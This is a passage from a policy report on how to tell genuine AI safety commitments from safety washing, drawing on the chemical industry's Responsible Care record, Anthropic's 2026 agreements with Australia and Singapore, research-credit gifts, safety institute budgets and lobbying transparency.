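|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 10 | 1 | 1 | Both gain 9, so both publish |
| Accept an outside veto | 10 | 4 | 15 | The committed company gains 6 and accepts; the uncommitted one would lose 5 and refuses |

The framework is equally easy for every company to adopt because it is only a document. The veto causes the committed company a few delays, but it would block models that the uncommitted company fully intended to sell. The veto works as a signal because the reward of 10 is more than the committed company loses (4) and less than the uncommitted company loses (15).

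Real companies are less tidy than this. Some committed companies would refuse a veto because they worry about trade secrets, and some uncommitted ones would accept it because they expect the tester to be lenient. Suppose, then, that 95% of committed companies and 90% of uncommitted ones publish a framework, while 60% of committed companies and 10% of uncommitted ones accept a veto. An outsider who begins by thinking that a company is as likely to be committed as not can update that view with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

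- After the company publishes a framework, the probability that it is committed is (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90), or about 51%.
- After it accepts a veto, the probability is (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10), or about 86%.

Publishing a framework therefore barely changes the outsider's mind. Since almost every company publishes one, failing to do so is more informative and lowers the probability from 50% to about 33%. A more suspicious outsider who began at 20% would move to about 21% after seeing the framework and to 60% after seeing the company accept the veto.

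The example also shows how a good signal can stop working. If vetoes impressed the public so much that the reputation was worth 20, the uncommitted company would gain 5 by accepting one. If it instead found a weak tester that blocked so few models that the veto cost it only 8, it would gain 2 by accepting. In either case, the veto would no longer separate the two kinds of company.

A real veto is also valuable apart from what it signals, because it stops dangerous releases even if the outsider has completely misjudged the company.

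### Five tests

Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for telling "thick" approaches to ethics from "thin" ones. A company should involve the people affected early and regularly, provide for independent outside oversight, and be open about why it made its decisions. It should have a stable set of standards that it can justify, rather than picking the most convenient ones. It should not use ethics as a substitute for human rights, and it should explain what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

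Wagner's six criteria are sensible, but a company could meet them all and still suffer no consequences for breaking its word, because he doesn't require the outside overseer to have any power. The criteria also don't rule out measures that a careless company could take just as easily. The tests below keep his demands for openness and independence, and add how hard a commitment would be for a careless company to copy and what happens to a company that breaks it. The consistency test comes from his main complaint, that companies use ethics to escape regulation. If they do, the best evidence will be what they ask lawmakers for.

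| Test | Question to ask | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Would a company that didn't care about safety find this too expensive to copy? | A developer lets an outside tester block its releases |
| Verifiability | Can someone outside the company check that it did what it said? | A government laboratory repeats the developer's tests on the model that customers use |
| Consequence | Does the company lose anything if it fails? | A missed test triggers a financial penalty under a contract |
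| Independence | Is the person who checks free of the company's money and influence? | A regulator chooses the auditor and pays the bill |
| Consistency | Does the company ask for the same things in private lobbying as it praises in public? | Its lobbyists support a bill that requires the audits its website recommends |

A company can seem to pass the cost test by spending heavily on something a careless company would want just as much, such as a research institute that attracts talented staff and favourable coverage. The test can also undervalue cheap measures that work well, such as the checklists that help surgeons and pilots.

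The most obvious way to fake verifiability is to make precise promises about trivial things. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer published a report by the promised date of 30 June, but they may not notice that its promise to handle severe risks "appropriately" is too vague to check. The developer might also let outsiders test a version of the model that differs from the one on sale. Conversely, a company that shares dangerous findings only with a government laboratory will look evasive to everyone else, though it may have good security reasons for doing so.

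Penalties can exist on paper without ever being applied, or be so small that a company treats them as a fee. A company that has never paid a penalty may have behaved well or may never have been inspected. Severe penalties can also backfire, because a developer punished for every flaw it reports may look less hard for flaws. Consequences also depend on verifiability, since a breach must be detected before anyone can punish it.

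Independence is probably the easiest to imitate, because the public rarely knows who pays whom. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies are the buyers and university ethics laboratories are the suppliers. An honest academic in such a laboratory may still avoid a research question that would upset the funder. Companies can also withdraw independence after they have taken credit for it. Independence is also of little use without knowledge, because an auditor who has no connection with the industry may not know where to look.

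A company can pass the consistency test by hiding any lobbying that contradicts its public position, or by leaving it to a trade association. An honest company can also fail, since a developer may want regulation in general but have good reasons to oppose a particular, badly drafted bill. The test measures only candour, so a company that opposes every safety rule both in public and in private would pass.

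### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. In a study of trade association codes, Nash found that such programmes have appeared only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. By that standard, the AI industry is a natural candidate for one.

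Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to waste. Companies had to work towards reducing pollution, but they chose their own targets and assessed their own progress each year on a form signed by their chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a persistent offender, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

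King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They could do so because American law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They used reports from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for the ten years to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Each weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds the US government treats as an emergency if spilled. That number is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, which gives a weight of 1, and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones, which gives a weight of 1/5,000. They added up each facility's weighted emissions and compared the total with an estimate of what a facility of that size, in that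 branch of the industry, would normally emit, to see whether it was unusually dirty or clean for its type. They then tracked how each company's figures changed from year to year.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that removes any permanent differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement, and the programme would have looked like a success without the comparison with non-members.

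According to King and Lenox, a shared industry code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once they all sign the same code, they look alike, and after an accident each can say that it was following accepted practice. The same could happen in AI if every developer publishes a framework with the same headings.

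Responsible Care had a panel of outside advisers. A former member thinks, in *Environmental Ethics*, that self-regulation can bring the public some benefit but nowhere near enough. The panel ended in 2000 and its successor in 2006, which the former member takes as a sign of the industry's tepid commitment. Cunningham (1994), in an Australian study in *Policing Pollution*, had already warned that the programme faced collective action problems, because each company could enjoy the industry's better reputation while leaving the effort to others.

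Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) carried the industry's reply to King and Lenox. The association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and was introducing a compulsory security programme, with outside verification. An industry representative pointed out that a recent world summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. The changes were a relevant answer, but the summit's approval has no bearing on how much pollution came out of the factories.

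From 2005, Responsible Care members needed certification from outside auditors. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists third-party checks among the features of successful programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He adds that a US government report credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

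Later research suggests that credit was premature. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared how members' emissions changed after certification became compulsory with how emissions changed at other chemical plants over the same period, and found no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect on their likelihood or severity. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, but there is no sign of a large one.

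A likely explanation is that the auditors checked the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental performance, but even a company with a flawless system can emit as much as before. Certification made the programme more verifiable and independent, but the auditors mostly verified paperwork. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake by hiring auditors to confirm that they have a process for assessing risk, but not to check whether the process has ever changed a decision.

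Still, the programme may have done some good before the audits began. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied almost 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimate that membership reduced such accidents by 69%, from about 4.3 a year per 100 member plants to about 1.3.

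This is the best evidence for self-regulation here, but it rests on a difficult estimate. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.6 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.1. The 4.3 estimates how many they would have had without the programme, allowing for the fact that more hazardous companies were more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran based this estimate on a separate air pollution law, which gave some companies an extra reason to join but, they argue, did not directly affect accidents. The overall result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually prefer, and the result for fatal accidents alone is not significant.

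If the estimate is roughly right, the same programme prevented accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that the difference depends on who bears the loss. An explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, and managers can often reduce the risk through closer attention. An annual form signed by the chief executive encourages that attention. Cutting pollution may require new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. They conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation.

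The same reasoning suggests that AI safety promises need the least supervision when they protect a developer's own customers. A developer has good reason to stop a model from leaking its customers' secrets, because those customers would leave. It has less reason to protect people who have never paid it, such as patients whose records an AI agent might expose. Without an outside enforcer, voluntary promises to protect those people are more likely to fail, as the pollution codes did.

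The American nuclear industry's scheme seems to have done better. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees's view that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent enough to be impartial and know enough to spot a problem.

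### Can anyone prove safety washing?

Inspectors can measure a chemical plant's emissions, and nearly everyone agrees that less arsenic is better, but there is no agreed measure of AI safety, or even agreement on what it includes. A researcher who worries mainly about losing control of advanced AI may see a company's work on offensive chatbots as a distraction and call it safety washing. The company's staff may sincerely believe that biased and offensive output is the more pressing danger. If so, the two sides only disagree about priorities, and the researcher is wrong to imply that the company is insincere.

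This objection is right about many accusations. Green (2021) argues that the main dispute in technology ethics is over what "ethics" entails and who gets to define it, and the same is true of "safety". De and colleagues, for instance, use a broad definition that covers inclusion and equitable access. A reader with a narrower definition might find less missing from the same 75 documents.

But a critic can accuse a company of breaking a promise without a theory of what it should have promised. If a developer promises to run a particular evaluation before every release and then skips it, the critic needs only the promise and the release records to show this, even if experts disagree about whether the evaluation is any good. Most of the five tests work this way, which is also why groups can score companies on their safety promises without first settling what safety is.

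A company could protect itself by making only vague promises. An outsider can test a promise by asking what the company would have to do to break it. If there is no plausible answer, the company has promised nothing, whatever experts think about safety. However, passing these tests doesn't prove that a developer is safe. It might make demanding promises, keep them all, let independent auditors confirm it, and still overlook the danger that matters most. That would be a safety failure, perhaps a terrible one, rather than display.

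The uncertainty is also awkward for the companies. A developer can't consistently tell critics that nobody knows what good practice is and tell customers that its own practice is excellent.

Pollution was also harder to measure than the objection implies. King and Lenox had to choose among several ways of ranking toxic chemicals, which often gave different results. The weights they chose had a correlation of 0.43 with one alternative and 0.13 with another, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. They reached the same findings with the alternative that agreed least with their own. They could check this only because Congress had required thousands of factories to report their releases of each chemical, long before anyone had settled how to combine the numbers. AI developers could likewise report incidents and skipped tests in a common format while researchers still disagree about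 which matter most.

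## Do local offices, local researchers and government agreements build public capacity?

In March 2026 Australia wrote down what it wants from companies that build data centres for AI. The Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026) is a policy document rather than a law, and has five parts:

1. National interest. Operators should protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions and deal openly with the communities around them.
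2. Energy. New data centres should not push up electricity prices. Their owners should secure new clean power or storage and pay their share of grid costs.
3. Water. Operators should use as little as they can, avoid drinking water where possible and report how much they use.
4. Skills. Operators should create secure, well-paid jobs and help to train Australians for them.
5. Research and local capability. Large providers of computing power should offer it to Australian researchers, small companies and non-profits on favourable terms. As part of any major investment, they "should deploy engineers and researchers in Australia".

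The government came close to asking for policy capacity only in the part on research, and even there it didn't specify what the researchers should study. A company could meet the expectation with a team that works on cooling systems or adapts models for mining companies.

In return, companies get faster decisions, because federal officials will give priority to the proposals that most closely match the expectations. Energy-intensive projects that match them poorly will get no priority. Those projects can still win approval, but a few months' delay may be expensive enough to make a developer short of computing power change its plans, so the expectations have more force than most voluntary promises.

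But that force applies only at the start, because the government set out no way to penalise a company that gets its permits, builds the data centre and then never hires the researchers. The government also gave no numbers or weights for its expectations, so an excellent plan for wind power might make up for hiring no researchers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin thinks the expectations in effect codify the social licence for data centres, while leaving implementation to later processes.

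A bigger gap is that the expectations apply to new or expanded data centres in Australia, not to AI models. A developer that serves Australians from servers in Oregon, or rents space in another company's data centre in Sydney, may have no project of its own for officials to assess. Anthropic was in roughly this position in early 2026. A ministerial brief by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, later released under freedom of information law, describes the United States as the only country where the company was building its own data centres.

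### What Anthropic signed

The agreement of 1 April partly fills this gap, because Anthropic accepts the expectations for its Australian operations in general. How much else Anthropic accepts depends on the verbs used in the agreement.

| Wording | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|
| "Is committed to" or "will" | Uphold Australia's laws and values; align its Australian operations with the expectations; promote and support skills development for workers |
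| "Intends", or no verb except the parties' shared intention to cooperate | Hold technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute; study AI's economic effects; forecast infrastructure needs; support start-ups, education and training; take steps to let local industry and researchers benefit from its infrastructure |
| "Explore" | Expand its presence in Australia; collaborate with universities, including on safety research; work with the public service |
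| "Recognises" or "welcomes" | Accept that Australia needs more energy; talk to the government about infrastructure planning |

None of the firm undertakings is about testing models. Anthropic already had to obey Australian law, and almost any training course would count as supporting skills. The clause that matters most for policy capacity, on exchanges with the AI Safety Institute, appears only as a noun phrase in a list of ways in which the parties "intend to cooperate". The promise to explore safety research with universities would be hard to break, since a single email would fulfil it.

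Anthropic comes closest to a promise about local researchers in its undertaking to align with the expectations. The relevant sentence is about what companies "should" do, and it applies only to providers of large-scale computing that make a major investment. In their press release, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, ministers Ayres and Charlton welcomed the commitment as covering "any future Australian operations", so there may have been little to align at the time. The department had also consulted Anthropic on the expectations, and its officials undertook to send the company a draft less than two weeks before publication. Accepting a standard it helped to shape is weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment than accepting one written without its input, though governments often consult the companies they hope to influence and may write more practical rules as a result.

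On the day of the signing, Anthropic described the agreement in firmer language than the text it had signed. It told the public that it would share findings about its models' emerging capabilities and risks, and take part in joint safety and security evaluations, but the agreement does not explicitly promise either. An Australian Government web page similarly lists things that Anthropic "will" do, including two that the agreement commits it only to "explore".

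Three weeks later Microsoft signed a more firmly worded agreement, which the Australian Government (2026) also published. In it, Microsoft "commits to meeting" the expectations and "will engage" in technical exchanges with the institute. It also agreed to include methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities in these exchanges, and stated an intention to work with the institute on emotional dependence on chatbots. Like Anthropic's, the agreement has no legal force, so Microsoft would suffer little more than embarrassment if it broke these commitments. But the firmer wording makes it easier for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept its word.

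Anthropic's vaguer text has a reasonable defence. Australia's institute was still recruiting, and a company can't settle a testing schedule with testers who haven't started work. The department's brief compares the agreement to a "head agreement", a general agreement that later, more detailed ones fill in, possibly including one on AI safety. If that comparison is right, the agreement should be judged by what follows it, and the public can do that only if somebody publishes the later agreements too.

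In the same brief, officials put investment first under "what we want", followed by recognition of the signing and management of AI's effects on the economy and society. The minister could have covered that list without discussing safety tests. But officials also told the minister that safety was one of the areas where they wanted to "turn intent into action".

### Agreements in Singapore

Singapore has signed agreements with several developers, mostly for help with using AI. In May 2026 it reached an agreement with OpenAI that the country's digital ministry, MDDI, values at more than S$300 million. OpenAI plans a laboratory where, in the next few years, more than 200 engineers and specialists will help Singaporean organisations use its models. It will also train teachers, software engineers and small businesses. Safety testing is not among the agreement's three pillars. Google and MDDI also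 announced a separate partnership, which is mainly about deploying AI and preparing workers for it, though it includes a secure "ecosystem".

Anthropic's agreement of 14 October has more to do with safety. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that the company pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models for safety and security. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) adds that the terms cover incident response, which Australia's April agreement does not mention. Between the two agreements, the Medicare portal breach became public, and Singapore's politicians were asking developers to report such incidents promptly. But Anthropic's regional head of policy said that Singapore would not get priority access to unreleased models. If officials can test a model only after its release, the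 public will already have it by the time they find any danger.

Singapore's government also has a financial interest in the company it will help to evaluate. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's major backers and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. This doesn't mean the ministry's testers will test Claude less strictly, but most people would want to know about the investment before reading the results.

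These agreements mix the ability to use AI with policy capacity, which is the ability to judge it. A country can gain a lot of one and very little of the other. An extra 200 engineers who can install AI in hospitals and banks make a country better at using AI, but not necessarily at judging it. Using models does help officials understand them, and a bank's engineers will notice faults that no laboratory test would reveal. But an engineer whose job is to make a deployment succeed has little reason to spend a month finding out whether the model could help someone attack a water plant.

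### Who the companies hire

Anthropic announced that its Sydney expansion reflected strong business demand and that the office would initially focus on enterprise, start-up and research customers. Capital Brief's *AI lab Anthropic launches Sydney office* reported that the company planned to hire early for sales, finance, recruiting, marketing and policy, along with engineers who help customers use the model. It hoped to add research and technical engineering roles in "the long term".

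Later recruitment followed that plan fairly closely. When the office opened on 27 April, Anthropic (2026) named Theo Hourmouzis, a senior executive from the data company Snowflake, to lead it and build a strategy around customers in Australia and New Zealand. The next day the company advertised for the region's first communications specialist, in *ANZ Communications Lead* (2026). In June it had six Australian openings for data centre engineers and operations staff, according to 赵, in *Anthropic在澳大利亚和日本大举招聘数据中心人才，加速亚太算力扩张*, a Chinese report that draws on the broadcaster CNBC. In July it advertised for someone to protect the buildings, in *Country Lead, Data Center Security* (2026). The data centre jobs are skilled and technical, and some of them arguably satisfy the "engineers" half of the government's phrase, but the people who do them will not be much help to a regulator who wants to know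 what Anthropic's models can do.

Vacancies are an imperfect guide because a company can recruit a researcher without advertising, or advertise a job and never fill it. Neither the expectations nor the agreement requires Anthropic to publish how many researchers it employs in Australia, so an outsider in late 2026 could count advertisements but not check whether the hoped-for research roles had materialised. Koh reports that in Singapore the company declined to give even a planned headcount. A government that wants local researchers could at least ask for a yearly figure, with sales engineers listed separately.

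Singapore's first vacancies were slightly different. Asia News Network's *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore* (2026) reported four on 4 June, in finance, product support and economic research. By October there were 12, in sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. OpenAI's offices suggest that the mix depends on what a company needs from a place. When it announced a Dublin office in 2023, its first in the European Union, the early openings included a lawyer, a policy lead and a privacy manager. London, where there were more AI researchers to hire, got research and engineering. It is reasonable for a company to hire lawyers in Dublin, a centre of privacy regulation, but a government can't assume a new office will bring research unless it has given the company some reason to do research there.

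Anthropic's *External Affairs, Australia* advertises a policy job in Canberra that combines several purposes. The recruit will advance "practical AI governance" and support the company's "commercial expansion". The duties include briefing people who want to understand AI safety, analysing bills, drafting submissions and running policy campaigns, which is lobbying in a broad sense. The recruit will also organise events that position Anthropic as a "thought leader", and work with academics and non-profits on discussion papers.

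Officials could learn a good deal from this person's briefings on how models behave in tests, even if the speaker has something to sell. A doctor can likewise learn from a drug company's representative, as long as there is someone else to ask. The post therefore adds most to policy capacity in countries that already have plenty of it, because their officials can check what they hear. Anthropic also wanted at least ten years' professional experience, in government or a related field, and established relationships with policymakers. Many people who fit that description are public servants, and hiring one would transfer some of the government's experience to the company.

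### What AUD 3 million in credits buys

Alongside the April agreement, Anthropic gave four Australian institutions AUD 3 million in API credits, which are prepaid use of Claude through its programming interface. The recipients were the Australian National University, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research, the Murdoch Children's Research Institute and Curtin University.

Suppose employing a researcher costs AUD 250,000 a year, including overheads. AUD 750,000 in cash would pay for three researcher-years at each institution, or 12 in all, enough for a team of four for three years. The same amount in credits would pay for none, because a university can't use credits to pay wages. An institution with cash could spend it on Claude, so cash is worth at least as much to it as the credits, and usually more.

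The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. If running the model costs 40 cents for each dollar that customers pay, the gift costs the company AUD 1.2 million rather than AUD 3 million. But 赵 reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic had only about half the computing power it needed. A company that short of computing power may have to turn away paying customers to serve free ones, which would bring the cost of the gift closer to the full AUD 3 million. Even so, the gift is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. A company that cared little about safety would also have a commercial reason to make it, since researchers who build their work around a model may go on to buy it.

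The credits may still do a lot of good. The Garvan Institute and its partners plan to automate the genetic analysis that is the main bottleneck in diagnosing children with rare diseases. If that works, families will get diagnoses sooner. Another project looks for treatments for childhood heart disease. But none of the projects Anthropic described is about AI safety or regulation. The project most relevant to policy capacity is at the Australian National University, where the School of Computing is building Claude into new courses. Its graduates will probably understand AI models better than their predecessors did, though they will know Anthropic's best.

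The credits also differ from what the government asked for in March. It wanted large providers to offer researchers *compute*, meaning time on their machines. A team with compute can run any model it chooses, study its internal workings or train its own, while API credits only let it send questions to Claude and read the answers. That is enough for some safety research, including attempts to make the model misbehave. Credits would therefore be useful to people who study AI risk, but these went to geneticists.

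### Do local researchers strengthen a country or drain it?

Officials want developers to do more technical work in Australia. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (September 2026) reported that they had argued for training frontier models in the country at a parliamentary inquiry. Abigail Bradshaw, head of Australia's cyberintelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, told the inquiry that her staff were learning about AI agents' abnormal behaviour "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". After the Medicare portal breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommended that the government keep encouraging developers to bring research, training and safety work to Australia, "to maximise leverage". It also recommended exploring secondments, which would temporarily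 place officials with developers or developers' staff in government.

Local researchers could help in three ways. They know things about frontier models that can't be learned from published papers, such as which safety tests are easy to fool. They can meet officials in person and work in the same time zone, which makes it easier for officials to ask basic questions before the answers are urgently needed. They can also build a career in Australia. Someone who spends five years at a developer in Sydney can later join a university or the AI Safety Institute without relocating, whereas a graduate who moves to San Francisco may never come back.

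How much officials learn depends on what the researchers are allowed to tell them. A junior scientist in Sydney won't be free to discuss an unreleased model informally with a regulator, and the decision to share a test result will probably still be made in California. A government also doesn't necessarily need a local research office to get access to advanced models. Bradshaw's agency already had the most advanced models available, through a digital connection to the United States.

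The career argument is better, but it assumes that the researchers would otherwise have left the country. If a developer hired 20 researchers in Sydney, 12 of them might otherwise have worked abroad and eight for Australian universities or the government. The country would gain 12 experts, but its public institutions would lose eight. Those institutions would gain overall only if more than eight of the 20 later moved into public jobs, and the salaries on offer don't encourage that.

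| Where the 20 would otherwise have worked | Who later moves to a public job | Change in public institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 abroad, 8 in public institutions | 5 | −3 |
| 12 abroad, 8 in public institutions | 10 | +2 |
| 18 abroad, 2 in public institutions | 5 | +3 |

AI researchers have generally moved away from public jobs. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Pay explains some of this shift, but industry's share of the largest AI models also rose, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, which gave scientists who wanted to study the most capable systems less reason to stay at a university. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that after AI professors left North American universities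 for companies, students from those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The study is about business rather than regulation, but losing good teachers presumably leaves students less prepared to work for a regulator too.

These findings are mostly American, and Australia may be different because so many of its best graduates go overseas. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary at the industry department, told the September inquiry that Australians had already returned from Silicon Valley to work at the AI Safety Institute. This supports the idea that people with experience at the frontier can end up in public service, but it also suggests that a government can bring them home by offering interesting public jobs, without first attracting a developer.

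Research money can also influence people who never change employer. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, found that at four leading North American universities, more than half of the AI faculty in computer science departments whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The study doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Medicine has better evidence on that point. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies and found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference, so some of it may come from the choice of question, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose.

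This doesn't make the Garvan Institute's genetics suspect, because the sponsor in most of those medical studies was selling the product under test, whereas Claude is only a tool in the genetics projects. The concern is what the same universities will study later. If Australia wants academics to examine Claude's dangers, some of the people best placed to do it may have colleagues whose projects run on Anthropic's credits. A head of department could notice this without anyone making a threat. Anthropic can also list four respected institutions in its announcement, which some readers will take as an endorsement.

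The same support can leave recipients dependent on a foreign company and on that company's government. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A software executive quoted in IT Brief Australia said the company cut off its flagship models worldwide over a single weekend. The executive's firm sells to organisations worried about losing access in this way, but the worry was widespread. In July a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the government would secure access against further American restrictions (MDDI, 2026). An Australian laboratory that had built its analysis around those models would have had to switch to another or wait. Bradshaw argued that hosting models in Australia would add resilience. Local hosting would help if a cable failed, but an American company would probably still have to obey an American order.

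A local office can also give either side leverage over the other. A developer with a large Australian office has more to lose from a quarrel with the government, but so does the government, which will have told voters about the jobs. The government may also make concessions before the company arrives. Officials told the inquiry that copyright law was the frontier developers' "key concern" about training models in Australia, and the government was consulting on changes to it. A country that weakens its rules to attract a company gains leverage over it only if it keeps some rules it is prepared to enforce.

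### What governments spend on their own experts

Australia's alternative to relying on developers is its AI Safety Institute. *AI on a budget* (Dudley-Nicholson) puts the institute's budget at AUD 29.9 million over four years, including AUD 3.5 million in the first. A table from the Parliament of Australia gives the total as AUD 29.8 million, and the research centre ADM+S gives it as AUD 29.4 million. Britain's institute gets about AUD 120 million each year.

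| | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per year | AUD 7.5 million on average; AUD 3.5 million in the first year | About AUD 120 million |
| Per resident | About AUD 0.28 | About AUD 1.70 |
| Staff it could employ at AUD 250,000 each, if it bought nothing else | 30 on average; 14 in the first year | 480 |

The British institute's annual budget is about 16 times the Australian institute's average and 34 times its first-year budget. Per person, Britain spends about six times Australia's average. The staff numbers in the table are upper limits, because both institutes must also pay for computing power, offices and outside research. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, far fewer than the table's 480. If the Australian institute divides its budget similarly, it might have about seven.

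Canada is a fairer comparison, since its institute has $50 million over five years, or about $10 million a year. Tim Ayres, the minister responsible for Australia's institute, told senators that it would have features comparable to those of the British and Canadian institutes and would grow stronger over time. A small institute can be useful if it concentrates on a few questions and relies on others for the rest. In May, Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information about frontier models, findings and good practice in testing them, according to the UK Government. Public Sector Executive adds that the two will explore staff exchanges. If these go ahead, an Australian who spends a year with the British testers will bring back methods that no developer chose to teach. Anthropic says its arrangements with Britain include early access, so some of what the British know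 comes from testing models before release. Australia may not learn what the company has shared in confidence.

The institute's job has since become harder. Ayres told senators that it would advise rather than regulate. In November the government announced plans for a separate AI safety regulator, under which the institute would carry out independent safety assessments of models, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided the people to do this work. The question was fair, because the institute has an average of AUD 7.5 million a year and several developers release new models every few months.

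In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026), member of parliament Kate Chaney argued for spending much more on the institute, up to AUD 100 million a year. She compares this with a federal budget of AUD 735 billion, of which it would be about 0.014%. The government could afford that, but the comparison doesn't show that the institute could spend the money well. Few Australians have tested a frontier model, and a sudden increase might mostly raise their salaries. But the shortage is also a reason to start early, because training testers takes years and a developer with a Sydney office will be competing for the same people.

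### What makes capacity public?

An expert in Sydney adds to public capacity only if the public can use what the expert knows. That depends on who chooses the questions, who may publish the answers and what remains if the company leaves. The table shows what is likely under several arrangements, though a contract could change almost any entry.

| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | Who may publish | What remains if the company leaves |
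|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's research team in Sydney | The developer | The developer | The people, if they stay in Australia |
| Credits for a university | The university, within what the model can do | The university | Results and skills, and software that needs a new model |
| An official on secondment at a developer | Mostly the developer | Whoever the secondment contract allows | A better-informed official |
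| Company money in a fund that a public research council controls | The council and the researchers | The researchers | Staff, methods and data |
| A public safety institute | The government | The government, subject to any confidentiality terms | Everything except access to that company's unreleased models |

A safety institute does well in the table, but the table can make it look better than it is. If only the developer can grant access to unreleased models, the developer has some say over which questions the government can ask. Governments may also suppress inconvenient findings, particularly about a company whose investment they have just announced. This is a reason to let universities test models too, and to guarantee in advance that they can publish after a short delay for security checks.

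Secondments to AI developers look useful because officials learn things that outsiders can't and take them back to a public job. The risk is that they also come back with the developer's view of the world or a job offer. A rule barring them from joining the host company for two years would deal with the job offer, but it probably wouldn't stop them from adopting the developer's views.

A company's research team can also help build public capacity if the company's agreement with the government is good enough. For example, a developer could let its Sydney researchers spend a day a week on problems chosen by the AI Safety Institute, with the right to publish jointly. The company would give up a fifth of the researchers' time and some control over their findings. If the office closed, the institute would still have the methods from that work, and the researchers might stay in Australia.

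Money is the simplest resource to put under public control. Anthropic could have given the same AUD 3 million in cash to a fund controlled by an Australian research council, on the sole condition that it be spent on safety research. The grant would have nearly matched the institute's first-year budget. The 12 researcher-years could have gone to people who were free to test Claude or a rival's model and publish whatever they found. A developer that expected them to find something embarrassing would have been reluctant to pay for the work, so Australians would also have learned more about the company from a cash grant than they did from the credits.

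## Whose interests do AI companies serve when they engage in policy?

Policy engagement can change the rules, which may be worth far more to a company than what it spends on influencing them. The influence isn't necessarily improper, since the company may be asking for a better law. Outsiders often can't tell, because they can see how much the company spent and what its chief executive said in public, but not what its lobbyists asked for.

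### What outsiders can see

| Channel | What the company does | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Answers legislators' questions | Nearly everything, if the hearing is open |
| Written submission | Sends a government its views on a proposal | The full text, sometimes months later |
| Private lobbying | Meets officials and suggests changes | In the United States, the total cost, the topics and the offices contacted |
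| Trade association | Pays dues to a group that lobbies for many companies | The group's position, but not which members wanted it |
| Political spending | Gives money to groups that support or attack candidates | In the United States, most donors to political committees, but often not the donors to nonprofits |
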